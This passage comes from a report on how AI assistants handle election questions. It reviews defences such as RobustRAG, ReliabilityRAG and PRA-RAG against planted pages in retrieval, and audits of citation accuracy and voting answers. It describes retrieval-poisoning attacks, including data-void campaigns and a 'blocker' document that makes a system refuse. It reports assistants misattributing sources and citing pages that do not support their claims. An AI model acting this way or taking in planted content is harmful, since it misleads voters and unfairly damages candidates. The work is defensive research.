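*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the retrieved pages without generating separate answers. It takes small combinations of the pages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations and builds the model's input from the combination at the centre. In a test with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly.

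### What the guarantees assume

All three methods need the honest pages to outnumber the planted ones.

| Method | How many planted pages the guarantee allows | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Fewer than the honest pages with useful information; most tests used one in ten | Honest answers that share keywords |
| ReliabilityRAG | Two in ten, or four if the contradiction checker never made a mistake | Planted answers that contradict honest ones |
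| PRA-RAG | Two in ten, if it compares pairs of pages | Honest combinations that have similar meanings |

The figure for PRA-RAG comes from counting pairs of pages. Ten pages make 45 pairs. With two planted pages, 28 pairs contain no planted page, which is more than half. With three, only 21 do, which is less than half, so the guarantee fails.

The guarantee for ReliabilityRAG also requires an accurate contradiction checker. With ten pages, two of them planted, the checker must wrongly find a conflict between two honest answers no more than about 6% of the time. Shen and colleagues' checker gets about 9% of an ordinary benchmark wrong, though only some of those errors are false conflicts. The guarantee is also strong only with many pages, so they tested small numbers of pages separately.

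The assumption that honest pages outnumber planted ones fails in data voids. Suppose that eight of the ten pages about a rumour come from one campaign and two are honest. The campaign's pages agree with one another, so they form the largest consistent set, and ReliabilityRAG would discard the honest pages. A model that read all ten together might at least have noticed the disagreement. Tan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that planting so many documents would be prohibitively expensive. That is reasonable for a question such as which mountain is the highest, but much less so for the invented Human Rights Watch report, which eleven Pravda sites carried. Merging copies before comparing pages would help, because the campaign's eight pages would count as one source against the two honest ones.

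Researchers also disagree about whether to trust search rank. Xiang and colleagues ignored it in 2024 because attackers can manipulate it. *ReliabilityRAG*, which Xiang co-wrote, uses it because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting such manipulation. Both arguments have merit, but the earlier caution looks wiser for little-covered races, because a site from VisionHeight's network outranked Ballotpedia on Google for a while in October 2026.

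These methods were not designed for contested questions, on which honest sources disagree. If six pages argue that a tax is fair and four argue that it is unfair, the largest consistent set contains the six. The assistant would then present the more common opinion as if nobody disputed it. The same can happen with a disputed fact, such as who bombed a building, if more newspapers carry one army's account. A developer could make better use of the contradiction check by having the assistant report the main groups of answers and the evidence for each.

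None of the three methods does much about slant. The campaign's Ledger would pass every comparison because its stories are accurate.

### Saying that reliable evidence is lacking

If the evidence is still weak after these steps, the assistant can leave the question open, as ChatGPT did when it declined to invent positions for the Senate candidate Rachel Fetty Anderson. This keeps the assistant from accepting a page's answer merely because no other page exists. As a rough rule, if an assistant stated a claim as fact only at odds of 10 to 1 or better, two independent sources at 4 to 1 each would be enough, since together they give 16 to 1. Forty copies of one such source would not be enough, because the odds would still be 4 to 1.

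An assistant can leave a question open without refusing to discuss it. On the morning after the fake video about James Talarico appeared, an assistant could have told voters that an anonymous account had posted an accusation, that no independent source had confirmed it, and when it had last searched. That answer would have served them better than a bare "yes" or a refusal.

Campaigns can also exploit an assistant's caution. Tan and colleagues describe a 2024 attack in which a single planted "blocker" document caused a system to refuse to answer a particular question. Someone who wants to suppress a true story about a politician may only need to create enough apparent contradiction for assistants to call the matter unclear. An assistant should therefore check what evidence a contradicting page offers before treating a well-supported report as doubtful.

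### Supplying evidence that someone has checked

Assistants sometimes lack good evidence even though it is online. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated. For each claim, the models had to choose which of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", it had received. The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages a model's performance on each rating, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one.

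Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that AI models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 at fact-checking when they relied on what they had learned in training. Letting them reason at length raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's seldom found relevant pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant ones with each claim. The best-scoring model reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

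The score of 0.90 is close to a best case. The database summarised the same fact-checker's articles that supplied the correct answers, so a model mostly had to read the right summary and pick the matching label. A new rumour would have no entry. The low scores also somewhat exaggerate the models' ignorance, because a model that chooses "Half True" where PolitiFact chose "Mostly True" gets no credit. The web search result is more useful to developers, because PolitiFact's articles were already on the open web and searching still brought only moderate gains. Better retrieval could therefore improve answers without any new fact-checking.

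New fact-checks seem to help too. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Morgan Wack and colleagues tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. Of the 2,268 answers, 81% rejected the fabrication, 3% repeated it, and 16% left unclear whether it was true. The models rejected fabrications 93% of the time when a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% for the rest. These averages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about three in ten of the fabrications.

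Part of the 17-point gap may have other causes. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have spread widely, and those claims also attract news coverage that a model could learn from. Wack and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that fact-checks help models through their training data. If so, a fact-check published today will mostly benefit later models, and it will help someone voting next week only if the assistant's search finds it.

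### Official data for voting questions

For questions about where, when and how to vote, developers can have an assistant request records from a data provider instead of searching the open web. The assistant must recognise that the question is about voting and work out the voter's jurisdiction. It then requests the record for that place, and the model puts it into words. Democracy Works supplies such records through its Elections API, which other companies' software can query. Its chief executive, Luis Lozada, explains in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that the data comes from the jurisdiction responsible for it, which reduces the risk that an assistant will repeat something a malicious source has altered. A campaign that published a thousand pages with the wrong registration deadline would not affect an answer that used this data.

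This protection covers only questions the data can answer, which excludes most questions about candidates. It also fails if the assistant doesn't recognise a voting question or has the wrong address. VoteMate, a nonprofit assistant, tries to extend the approach by adding information from Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and other vetted sources to Democracy Works' data. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned comparison of VoteMate with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality and which election questions each will answer.

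Developers can also send voters to an official or nonpartisan site. Claude shows a banner for TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works, next to its answers about elections. The banner is separate from the model's text, so voters can still use it when the answer is wrong. Referrals that depend on the model are less certain. OpenAI pledged before the 2024 election to direct voters to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers collected for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* did so.

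The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in two rounds. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, neither made any in 402 answers. That is encouraging, but the rounds covered different states and questions. From about February 2, partway through the second round, Google also often replaced its written summary with a list of links. Such a list contains no statements that could be wrong, so Google's zero is less informative than ChatGPT's.

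An accurate answer can also be of little use. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, mostly in large fields that were still changing. It mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. For questions about the nearest polling place, those figures rose to 88.2% and 100%. Both assistants could evidently refer voters to the official site, and did so when they could not answer the question themselves. Developers could include that link in every answer about voting.

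### Voting questions in Spanish

In their voting-rules audit, Greene and Shapiro of Princeton and their partners at the University of Pennsylvania found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. Two other audits from 2026 give an idea of the size of the gap.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They asked voters' questions about ten states and collected 2,400 answers. On ordinary questions about voting, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The share that was outdated or wrong rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 slipped from 89% accurate and complete to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%.

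When asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, the models refuted the claims about as often in Spanish as in English. Their weakness in Spanish therefore seems to be more with local rules and deadlines than with resisting well-known falsehoods.

The other audit found that assistants often fail to answer voting questions in Spanish. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) commissioned the research from the consultancy Dewey Digital and reported it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, so many readers would have had trouble checking the answers.

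Official data should narrow this gap, because a deadline in a database is the same whatever language the voter uses. The audits don't show whether it has. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election features of the consumer products. In the Dewey Digital research, Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about a third of the time and ChatGPT's about a tenth, although the companies that make them both work with Democracy Works. The models may not have received the official data for those answers, or they may have used it badly.

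### Monitoring and correction after release

Some chatbot errors disappear without any visible intervention. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the first five months. For instance, most of the models it asked mistook an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window for a real photograph. Some chatbots kept giving wrong answers, but others gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, which suggests that their search had found the correction.

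Developers can see which sites their assistants cite, so they can look for suspicious ones before a fact-checker reports them. If a site that their assistants didn't cite last month appears in hundreds of answers about House races, somebody should review it. This check could have flagged the Kalamazoo Beacon without anyone having to judge its articles. It would also flag an honest new site that had just broken a big story, so a person should decide what to do next.

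The fastest remedy is to remove a bad site from search, though the false claim may survive on other sites or in what the model learned during training. Any remedy is worth testing with new wordings, other languages and related claims.

Outside auditors could help if they worked faster. Greene and Shapiro argue for audits in near real time because propaganda and models both change constantly. They are now working with Doublethink Lab to measure how often models repeat narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's election.

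Even a quick correction doesn't reach people who have already asked. A voter who read on Tuesday that the accusation against Talarico was real would have had to ask again to learn otherwise, and might have voted by then. An assistant that keeps a user's past conversations could add a correction to the old answer or show one the next time the user returns.

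## Showing readers where an answer comes from

Even if a developer can't keep every bad page out of an answer, it can help readers notice one. It can disclose which page supports each sentence, who owns and funds the page's publisher, how the assistant selected its sources, and how strong or disputed the evidence is. As of the end of 2026, the main assistants routinely link to pages but disclose little else.

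| What a developer can disclose | What readers usually get |
|---|---|
| Which page supports which sentence | Links beside or below the text, though some answers have none |
| Who owns and funds the publisher | The site's name, and rarely anything about who is behind it |
| How the assistant selected its sources | General statements on the company's website |
| How strong or disputed the evidence is | Whatever the model happens to write about it |

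### Measuring citation support

To measure citation support, researchers split an answer into statements and compare each one with the cited pages:

citation support = statements that a cited page backs / statements checked

Suppose an assistant writes, "Dana Keller, who took office in 2019, voted for a budget that cut rural hospital funding," and links to the legislature's roll call. The sentence contains three claims: the year, the vote and the cut. The roll call shows only the vote, so it supports one of the three. But if another sentence in the answer links to Keller's official biography, which gives the year, a researcher who accepts any page cited anywhere in the answer would count two of the three as supported. This more lenient standard is less useful to a reader, who might have to open every link to find the right one.

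In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) accepted any cited page as support for a fact. They ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each Overview into single facts and replaced pronouns with names so that each fact made sense alone. It then compared each fact with the text of the cited pages and assigned one of five labels.

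| Label | Share of claims | What it means | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it only in broader terms | The time the 2026 Oscars would end |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages conflict | Whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a flight around it without entering orbit) |
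| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it | A particular site sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of 98,020 claims were unsupported, counting those that were ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. Overviews made about 13 claims each on average, and 58% of those checked had at least one unsupported claim. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

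The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect the text of cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed before the program read them, which made some accurate forecasts look wrong. In overviews about politics, about 6% of claims were unsupported, which is better than average, but the study included only 162 of these overviews.

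Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, applied a stricter test and got a much worse result. They entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and checked each statement in the Overviews against the pages cited for it. They estimate that those pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One Overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages.

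The stricter rule probably explains part of the difference. The subject doesn't, because health was the best-supported category in Xu and colleagues' study, at about 95%. The health questions were also long and often complicated, unlike most trending searches, and the program that checked the statements was less reliable. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100, and most of its mistakes were rejections of statements the coders accepted. The 56.7% already includes a correction for this. Anyone comparing two figures for citation support needs to know which pages the researchers accepted and how well their checking program worked.

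An answer can be fully supported by its citations and still be inaccurate. Agnoli and colleagues graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that the better-supported ones were no more accurate. Xu and colleagues found little connection between how credible the cited sites were and how faithfully the Overviews represented them, so choosing better sources would not solve the problem by itself.

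### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest studies of how assistants answer news questions. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to each of four assistants, the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They then rated 2,709 answers.

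The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing issue in 31%. Sourcing issues included claims the cited page did not support, answers with no sources, and attributions that nobody could check.

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18% instead of 31%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often named a broadcaster without citing it. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" but linked to five pages, none of them from CBC.

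The wording of the questions may have encouraged false attributions. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU acknowledges that Gemini may have claimed to follow that request without doing so. Ordinary questions might produce fewer false attributions. The raters were also judging how assistants treated their own employers' journalism, and those employers want more control over how AI companies use it.

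Assistants with better sourcing were not noticeably more accurate. Perplexity sourced its answers much better than Gemini, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. A long list of links did not mean careful research either. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but used only three. One of the unused pages was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that do not support the text.

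The EBU's 31% is a share of answers and the 11% for AI Overviews is a share of claims, so comparing them doesn't show that Overviews are better. The two figures also cover different products and questions, and the EBU's journalists could ignore a trivial mismatch that a program would count.

Assistants did seem to be improving. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. But it was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had probably not published another round by then. Developers have since replaced the models the EBU tested.

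### Who is behind a source

A voter cannot tell from a link to the Kalamazoo Beacon who pays for the site. In NewsGuard's audit of election answers, only one of 168 identified a cited site as partisan, so assistants evidently did not routinely label ownership or political ties in September 2026.

NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, shows a reliability score next to each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. Only subscribers who have installed it see the scores, although NewsGuard (2026) announced the feature in May under the headline "NewsGuard's Reliability Ratings Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses". The announcement does not describe any involvement by OpenAI or Google, and Novaknown also calls the extension an add-on. Because it works in web browsers, it presumably does nothing in the assistants' phone apps.

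The extension provides information that the assistants leave out. Next to a link to TASS, the Russian state news agency, it shows a score of 15 out of 100. According to Mozilla's page for the extension, each rated site also has a report on its ownership and financing. But a new look-alike site is unlikely to be rated while voters are reading about it. An assistant could at least tell them that the site is six weeks old and names no owner. A program can check both facts without judging the site's politics.

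An answer can leave out important context even when readers know who owns its sources. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. Most readers would know who runs those sites, but the answer didn't mention that two changes to the constitution had allowed Putin to stay in office for so long.

### How the assistant chose its sources

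Google describes AI Overviews as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the domains that Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Google's statement could still be true, since a page in eleventh place might count as a top result, but readers can't learn from it how the system picks its sources.

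Google also does not publish its criteria for deciding whether to show an Overview. Its documentation mentions withholding them on sensitive or fast-changing topics. In the study, Overviews appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics and 26.6% of those about health, which is also a sensitive topic. The documentation also lists high confidence in the response's quality as a condition for showing an Overview. A missing Overview might therefore mean the evidence is weak, but someone searching has no way to know.

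OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have each disclosed parts of how they select sources, such as a partner for voting data, a preferred source or a licensing deal. Voters cannot tell from these announcements whether a deal affected the answer on their screen, but they could tell from a short note beside a link, such as "licensed partner".

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* why the choice of sources matters even when every source is respectable. They asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication, and found that the chatbots relied on substantially different sources for the same events. Users could not see these differences. The researchers also warn that some developers may have had broader permission to read the BBC's pages, which would have given their chatbots an advantage.

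Readers also need to know what an assistant could not read. In the EBU study, ChatGPT falsely told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on the World Cup. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. Of the 108 sources that ChatGPT cited for Radio-Canada, 58% were Wikipedia pages. The EBU thinks this may be because CBC/Radio-Canada is among the publishers suing OpenAI. An assistant that cannot use a publisher's articles should say so, so that readers don't mistake a lack of access for a lack of coverage.

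A simple rule for choosing sources is easier to disclose. NewsGuard's own news chatbot uses only sites that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable, about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 it has rated. Readers know what the rule is, even if they object to it.

### How strong the evidence is

When assistants express doubt at all, they mostly do so in the wording of the answer. The journalists in the EBU study complained that this wording was too confident. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. A BBC evaluator criticised Gemini for filling a gap with explanation when the honest answer was "we don't know".

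When asked how many people died in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, AI assistants gave answers with significant issues 47% of the time, even without counting sourcing problems. This was one of the highest rates in the study. A death toll changes as rescuers work, so reports from different days give different numbers. Stating the latest count, its date and the organisation that announced it would have avoided much of the confusion.

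Developers could also use the researchers' methods to check an answer before it appears. For 1.4% of the claims in AI Overviews, the cited pages disagreed with one another, and for another 2.7% a cited page contradicted the Overview. Someone who read only the Overview would not have known about these conflicts. A program that can find them in published answers could also check a draft and have the model rewrite the sentence or describe the disagreement, though this would take more computing and delay the answer.

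### What readers do with citations

Survey figures for how often people open links depend on whom they count. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people across 27 countries always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% for search engines. That 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't use chatbots for news. Among people who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. For AI answers in search results, the figure was 33% in a 2025 Reuters Institute survey that the Social Science Research Council summarises, while 28% said they rarely or never clicked.

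People may overstate how often they check. A UK study by Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers found a lower figure for chatbots, though not for AI answers in search results. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. The association's members lose money when readers don't click, so it has an interest in publicising low figures. But Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that recorded people's behaviour and found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

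*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a survey in nine countries in which 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Only 21% gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI, while 64% chose faster and easier answers.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. The study compared answers with no citations, one or five, and used both relevant and random citations. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found problems or because suspicious people are more likely to check.

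In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), replacing a valid link with a broken or irrelevant one had no measurable effect on participants' trust or their willingness to share the answer. The simplest explanation is that few participants opened the link. The evidence is weaker for irrelevant links because the researchers collected fewer ratings of those answers, which made the estimate less precise.

The evidence that source labels change people's judgement is weak. In a randomised experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2022, Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested an earlier version of NewsGuard's browser labels. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their belief in false claims, though the people who had read the most unreliable news showed signs of improvement. The labels appeared in search results and social media feeds, so the results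 may not apply to AI answers, where the reader may never visit the site.

A high rating could discourage readers from checking the source. Reeves reports that about a third of users feel no need to click when they completely trust the source. If an assistant misrepresents a BBC article, a high rating next to the link may make the reader more confident in a sentence that the BBC never published.

Telling readers about a source in the answer itself may work better. The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news have asked one how reliable a news source is, so many readers already want this information and are willing to take it from the assistant.

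### One answer, written twice

Take the question "Did Dana Keller vote to cut money for rural hospitals?" In this version of the invented case, she voted for a state budget that raised hospital funding by less than inflation. The Tri-County Ledger, which her opponent's campaign secretly funds, called her vote a cut. An answer with weak disclosure might read:

> Yes. Dana Keller voted to cut funding for rural hospitals, a decision that has angered patients across the district. (Links: Tri-County Ledger; state legislature)

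An answer with good disclosure might read:

> Keller voted for the state budget on March 12 (link: legislature's roll call). It raised rural hospital funding by 2%, from $200 million to $204 million (link: state budget office). Prices rose by about 3% (link: federal price statistics), so the money buys slightly less than before. Keller calls the change an increase (link: Keller's website), and Keller's opponent calls it a cut (link: opponent's website). The Tri-County Ledger also calls it a cut, but the site is less than a year old and does not name its owner, so this assistant does not treat it as independent evidence. A search on October 20 found no independent study of the budget's effect on local hospitals. The Capital Herald has covered the vote but does not let this assistant read its articles. The assistant's developer has no paid agreement with any publisher cited here.

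The weak answer could get full marks for citation support, because the Ledger's story does call the vote a cut and quote angry patients. The second link, to the roll call, makes the answer look better supported but shows only how Keller voted.

The better answer takes much longer to read, which is a drawback because most people use assistants for speed. A developer could show the first two paragraphs and put the third behind a "How this answer was sourced" button. But if the answer relied on the Ledger, the warning about its owner would need to stay in the main text, because many readers would never press the button.

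### Whether publishing the rules helps manipulators

Developers have good reason to keep some selection rules secret. If a company announced that its assistant ignores sites less than six months old, the operator of a network of look-alike sites could register new ones seven months before an election. If the company said it accepts any site with a NewsGuard score of at least 60, the operator could look for the easiest way to reach 60.

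This objection is much stronger for some rules than for others. Developers can disclose at little risk that they pay a newspaper or that their assistant prefers official election offices, because knowing this doesn't help anyone get a false story past the newspaper's editors or turn a campaign into an election office. They have more reason to hide the exact signals that connect sites to a common operator, such as shared servers or registration times, because an operator who knew them could avoid them. The risk of publishing a blocklist falls in between. Publishing it would show operators which sites to abandon, but they can often find that out by asking the assistant about stories that only their sites carry.

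Keeping the rules secret also protects less than it seems to, because anyone can ask an assistant hundreds of questions and see which sites it cites. Political campaigns already use tools such as CampSight to track how they appear in AI answers. A well-funded operation can work out many of the rules this way, but the laid-off reporter who runs the honest version of the Ledger probably can't. Without published rules, the reporter would not know why assistants ignore the site or how to appeal.

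Some attempts to satisfy a published rule would be welcome. NewsGuard publishes its criteria and the points for each, and a site that starts correcting its errors and naming its real funders to earn those points has improved.

Outside researchers could examine, in confidence, the rules that developers need to keep secret. Xu and colleagues want Google to publish performance targets for each subject and to share data with independent researchers through formal agreements. They needed a great deal of engineering to observe AI Overviews from the outside for just 40 days. With direct access, researchers could test whether a hidden rule excludes honest local news sites and publish the error rate without revealing the rule.

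## What is lost and gained by restricting sources

An assistant that reads only vetted sources is harder to manipulate, but it answers fewer questions, and somebody has to decide what it may read. The best measurements of this trade-off come from Iceland, where voters rejected resuming talks on joining the European Union (EU) by 52.8% to 47.2% in a referendum on August 29, 2026 (Ha and Melley, 2026, *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations*).

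### Two ways to answer 287 questions

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefurinn, a state-funded but editorially independent service that answers the public's questions about the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs tested for the service before its relaunch. The researchers generated 287 questions from material about the referendum debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once with each design. One design used a curated corpus of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service. The other searched the open web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

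Five reviewers produced 551 evaluations covering 262 of the curated answers and 187 of the web answers. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and could flag any source it cited.

| Measure | Curated corpus | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Accurate, among evaluations that found the question answered | 89% | 85% |
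| Publishable with minor edits, among the same evaluations | 87% | 72% |

The reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. For 82 of these, only the web answer addressed the question, and for eight, only the curated one did. In 87% of the cases where the curated version failed, the model wrote that the service's articles did not contain enough information. When the articles did cover a question, the curated answers were about as accurate as the web answers and closer to being publishable.

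Reviewers flagged web sources 110 times, 87 times as untrustworthy and 23 times as irrelevant. In their comments, they complained most often about partisan outlets, opinion pieces, and second-hand reports where the original document was available. They flagged only about 10% of the cited web sources, but the average answer cited nearly six, so more than a third of the answers had at least one flagged source.

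How well an answer read didn't reveal whether its sources were poor. Reviewers thought 73% of the web answers with a flagged source read well, compared with 83% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. They were willing to publish only 47% of the answers with flagged sources, compared with 81% of the others, but they had just inspected those sources, which ordinary readers seldom do.

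### A list that the model mostly ignored

Listing trusted domains in the prompt had little effect. In a separate test, Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions through web search with and without the list. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. Even with the list, the average answer cited only about one listed source and more than three others. A search filter, unlike the prompt, would have enforced the list.

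Enforcing this list would have caused other problems. None of the eleven sites in its section on reputable news outlets publishes mainly in Icelandic. The list leaves out RÚV, the public broadcaster, which is Iceland's most widely used news source and the one that the most people rate as politically independent. It includes the website of European Movement Ireland, which favours European integration, although one reviewer flagged an article because the European Movement had published it. The list came from a doctoral student's fact-checking project, and nothing suggests bad faith. Any list-maker can leave such gaps, and the assistant's users could not easily notice them.

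RÚV's case also shows how unpredictable open search can be. The service cited RÚV in none of the 287 web answers, but in the prompt test the same model cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without. For that test, the researchers had changed the model's citation format and run it on different days. Neither change was an editorial decision, but one of them may have determined whether voters saw the country's main newsroom among the sources.

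### How far the figures can be trusted

The 35% and the 6% measure different things, because reviewers could flag a web source as untrustworthy or irrelevant but a curated article only as outdated. They had no way to record bias in the service's own articles. The curated articles date from 2011 to 2013, so an up-to-date corpus would probably have contained answers to many more than half of the questions.

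The reviewers were social science students who were paid per answer and could see which version they were judging. Most flags reflect one student's opinion, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. A language model generated the questions, which leaned towards reasoning about policy, so real voters might have asked easier or stranger ones.

Political bias is possible too. Iceland's foreign ministry funded the work, though it had no role in the evaluation, and the prime minister campaigned for resuming EU membership talks. The reviewers had studied European affairs and may have sympathised with the EU. They most often flagged Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes membership. Its audience leans strongly to the right, but so does that of *Viðskiptablaðið*, a business newspaper they never flagged, so left-right bias is unlikely to explain the flags. However,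 the newspaper's readers lean internationalist and Útvarp Saga's audience leans nationalist, so the reviewers' views on the EU may still have influenced what they flagged.

### The trade-off over 1,000 questions

Suppose voters ask the service 1,000 questions, the rates from the study hold, and answers that address the question are as likely to have a flagged source as those that don't. The table adds a third design, in which the assistant tries the curated corpus first and searches the web only if the corpus fails. For this design, suppose also that web search would do as well on the leftover questions as it did overall, which roughly fits the results for the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions.

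| Design | Answered, no flagged source | Answered, with a flagged source | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated corpus only | 456 | 29 | 515 |
| Open web only | 595 | 320 | 85 |
| Curated corpus first, then the web | 762 | 194 | 44 |

Which design is best depends on how much harm a missing answer does compared with a bad source:

total cost = missing answers × cost of each + answers with a bad source × cost of each

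If a missing answer costs 1, the totals are:

| Cost of a bad source | Curated corpus only | Open web only | Corpus first, then the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 544 | 405 | 238 |
| 2 | 573 | 725 | 432 |
| 5 | 660 | 1,685 | 1,014 |

Of the two designs that Einarsson and colleagues tested, the open web is better than the curated corpus unless a bad source is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a missing answer. On these assumptions, the combined design always beats the open web, and it beats the curated corpus unless a bad source is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as a missing answer.

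The combined design depends on the assistant recognising when the corpus has failed, which is hard. The model's own statement that the articles lack information is an obvious signal but an unreliable one, because it appeared in 70% of all curated answers, including roughly half of those that did address the question. An assistant that turned to the web whenever it saw the statement would discard many good answers. It could instead keep the curated answer and add web material under a separate heading.

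The thresholds also depend heavily on the definition of "bad". An answer with a flagged source can still be accurate. If "bad" means inaccurate instead, the study's figures imply about 137 bad answers from the open web and 53 from the curated corpus. The open web would then be better unless an inaccurate answer were more than about five times as bad as a missing one.

Updating the corpus would move the threshold in the other direction. If editors updated it so that it answered 80% of questions with the same 6% rate of flagged sources, the open web would be better only if a bad source did less than about 0.4 times as much harm as a missing answer. Much of the apparent loss from restricting sources in Iceland came from not updating the articles for 13 years.

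The two costs vary with the situation. A missing answer does less harm when the assistant can send the voter somewhere better. In Iceland, it could have named the official website described in the National Electoral Commission's *Information website on the matter of referendum* (2026), which offered impartial information. The commission also planned to send a brochure to every home. Voters in Dana Keller's state senate race may have nothing comparable. If the assistant gives them no answer, some will search for her name and find the campaign-funded site the assistant avoided.

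A bad source does more harm when many people ask the same question shortly before a vote, or when the answer carries a public institution's name. A missing answer mostly harms the person who asked, while a false accusation against a candidate also harms the candidate and everyone who wanted a fair election.

### Who loses when sources are restricted

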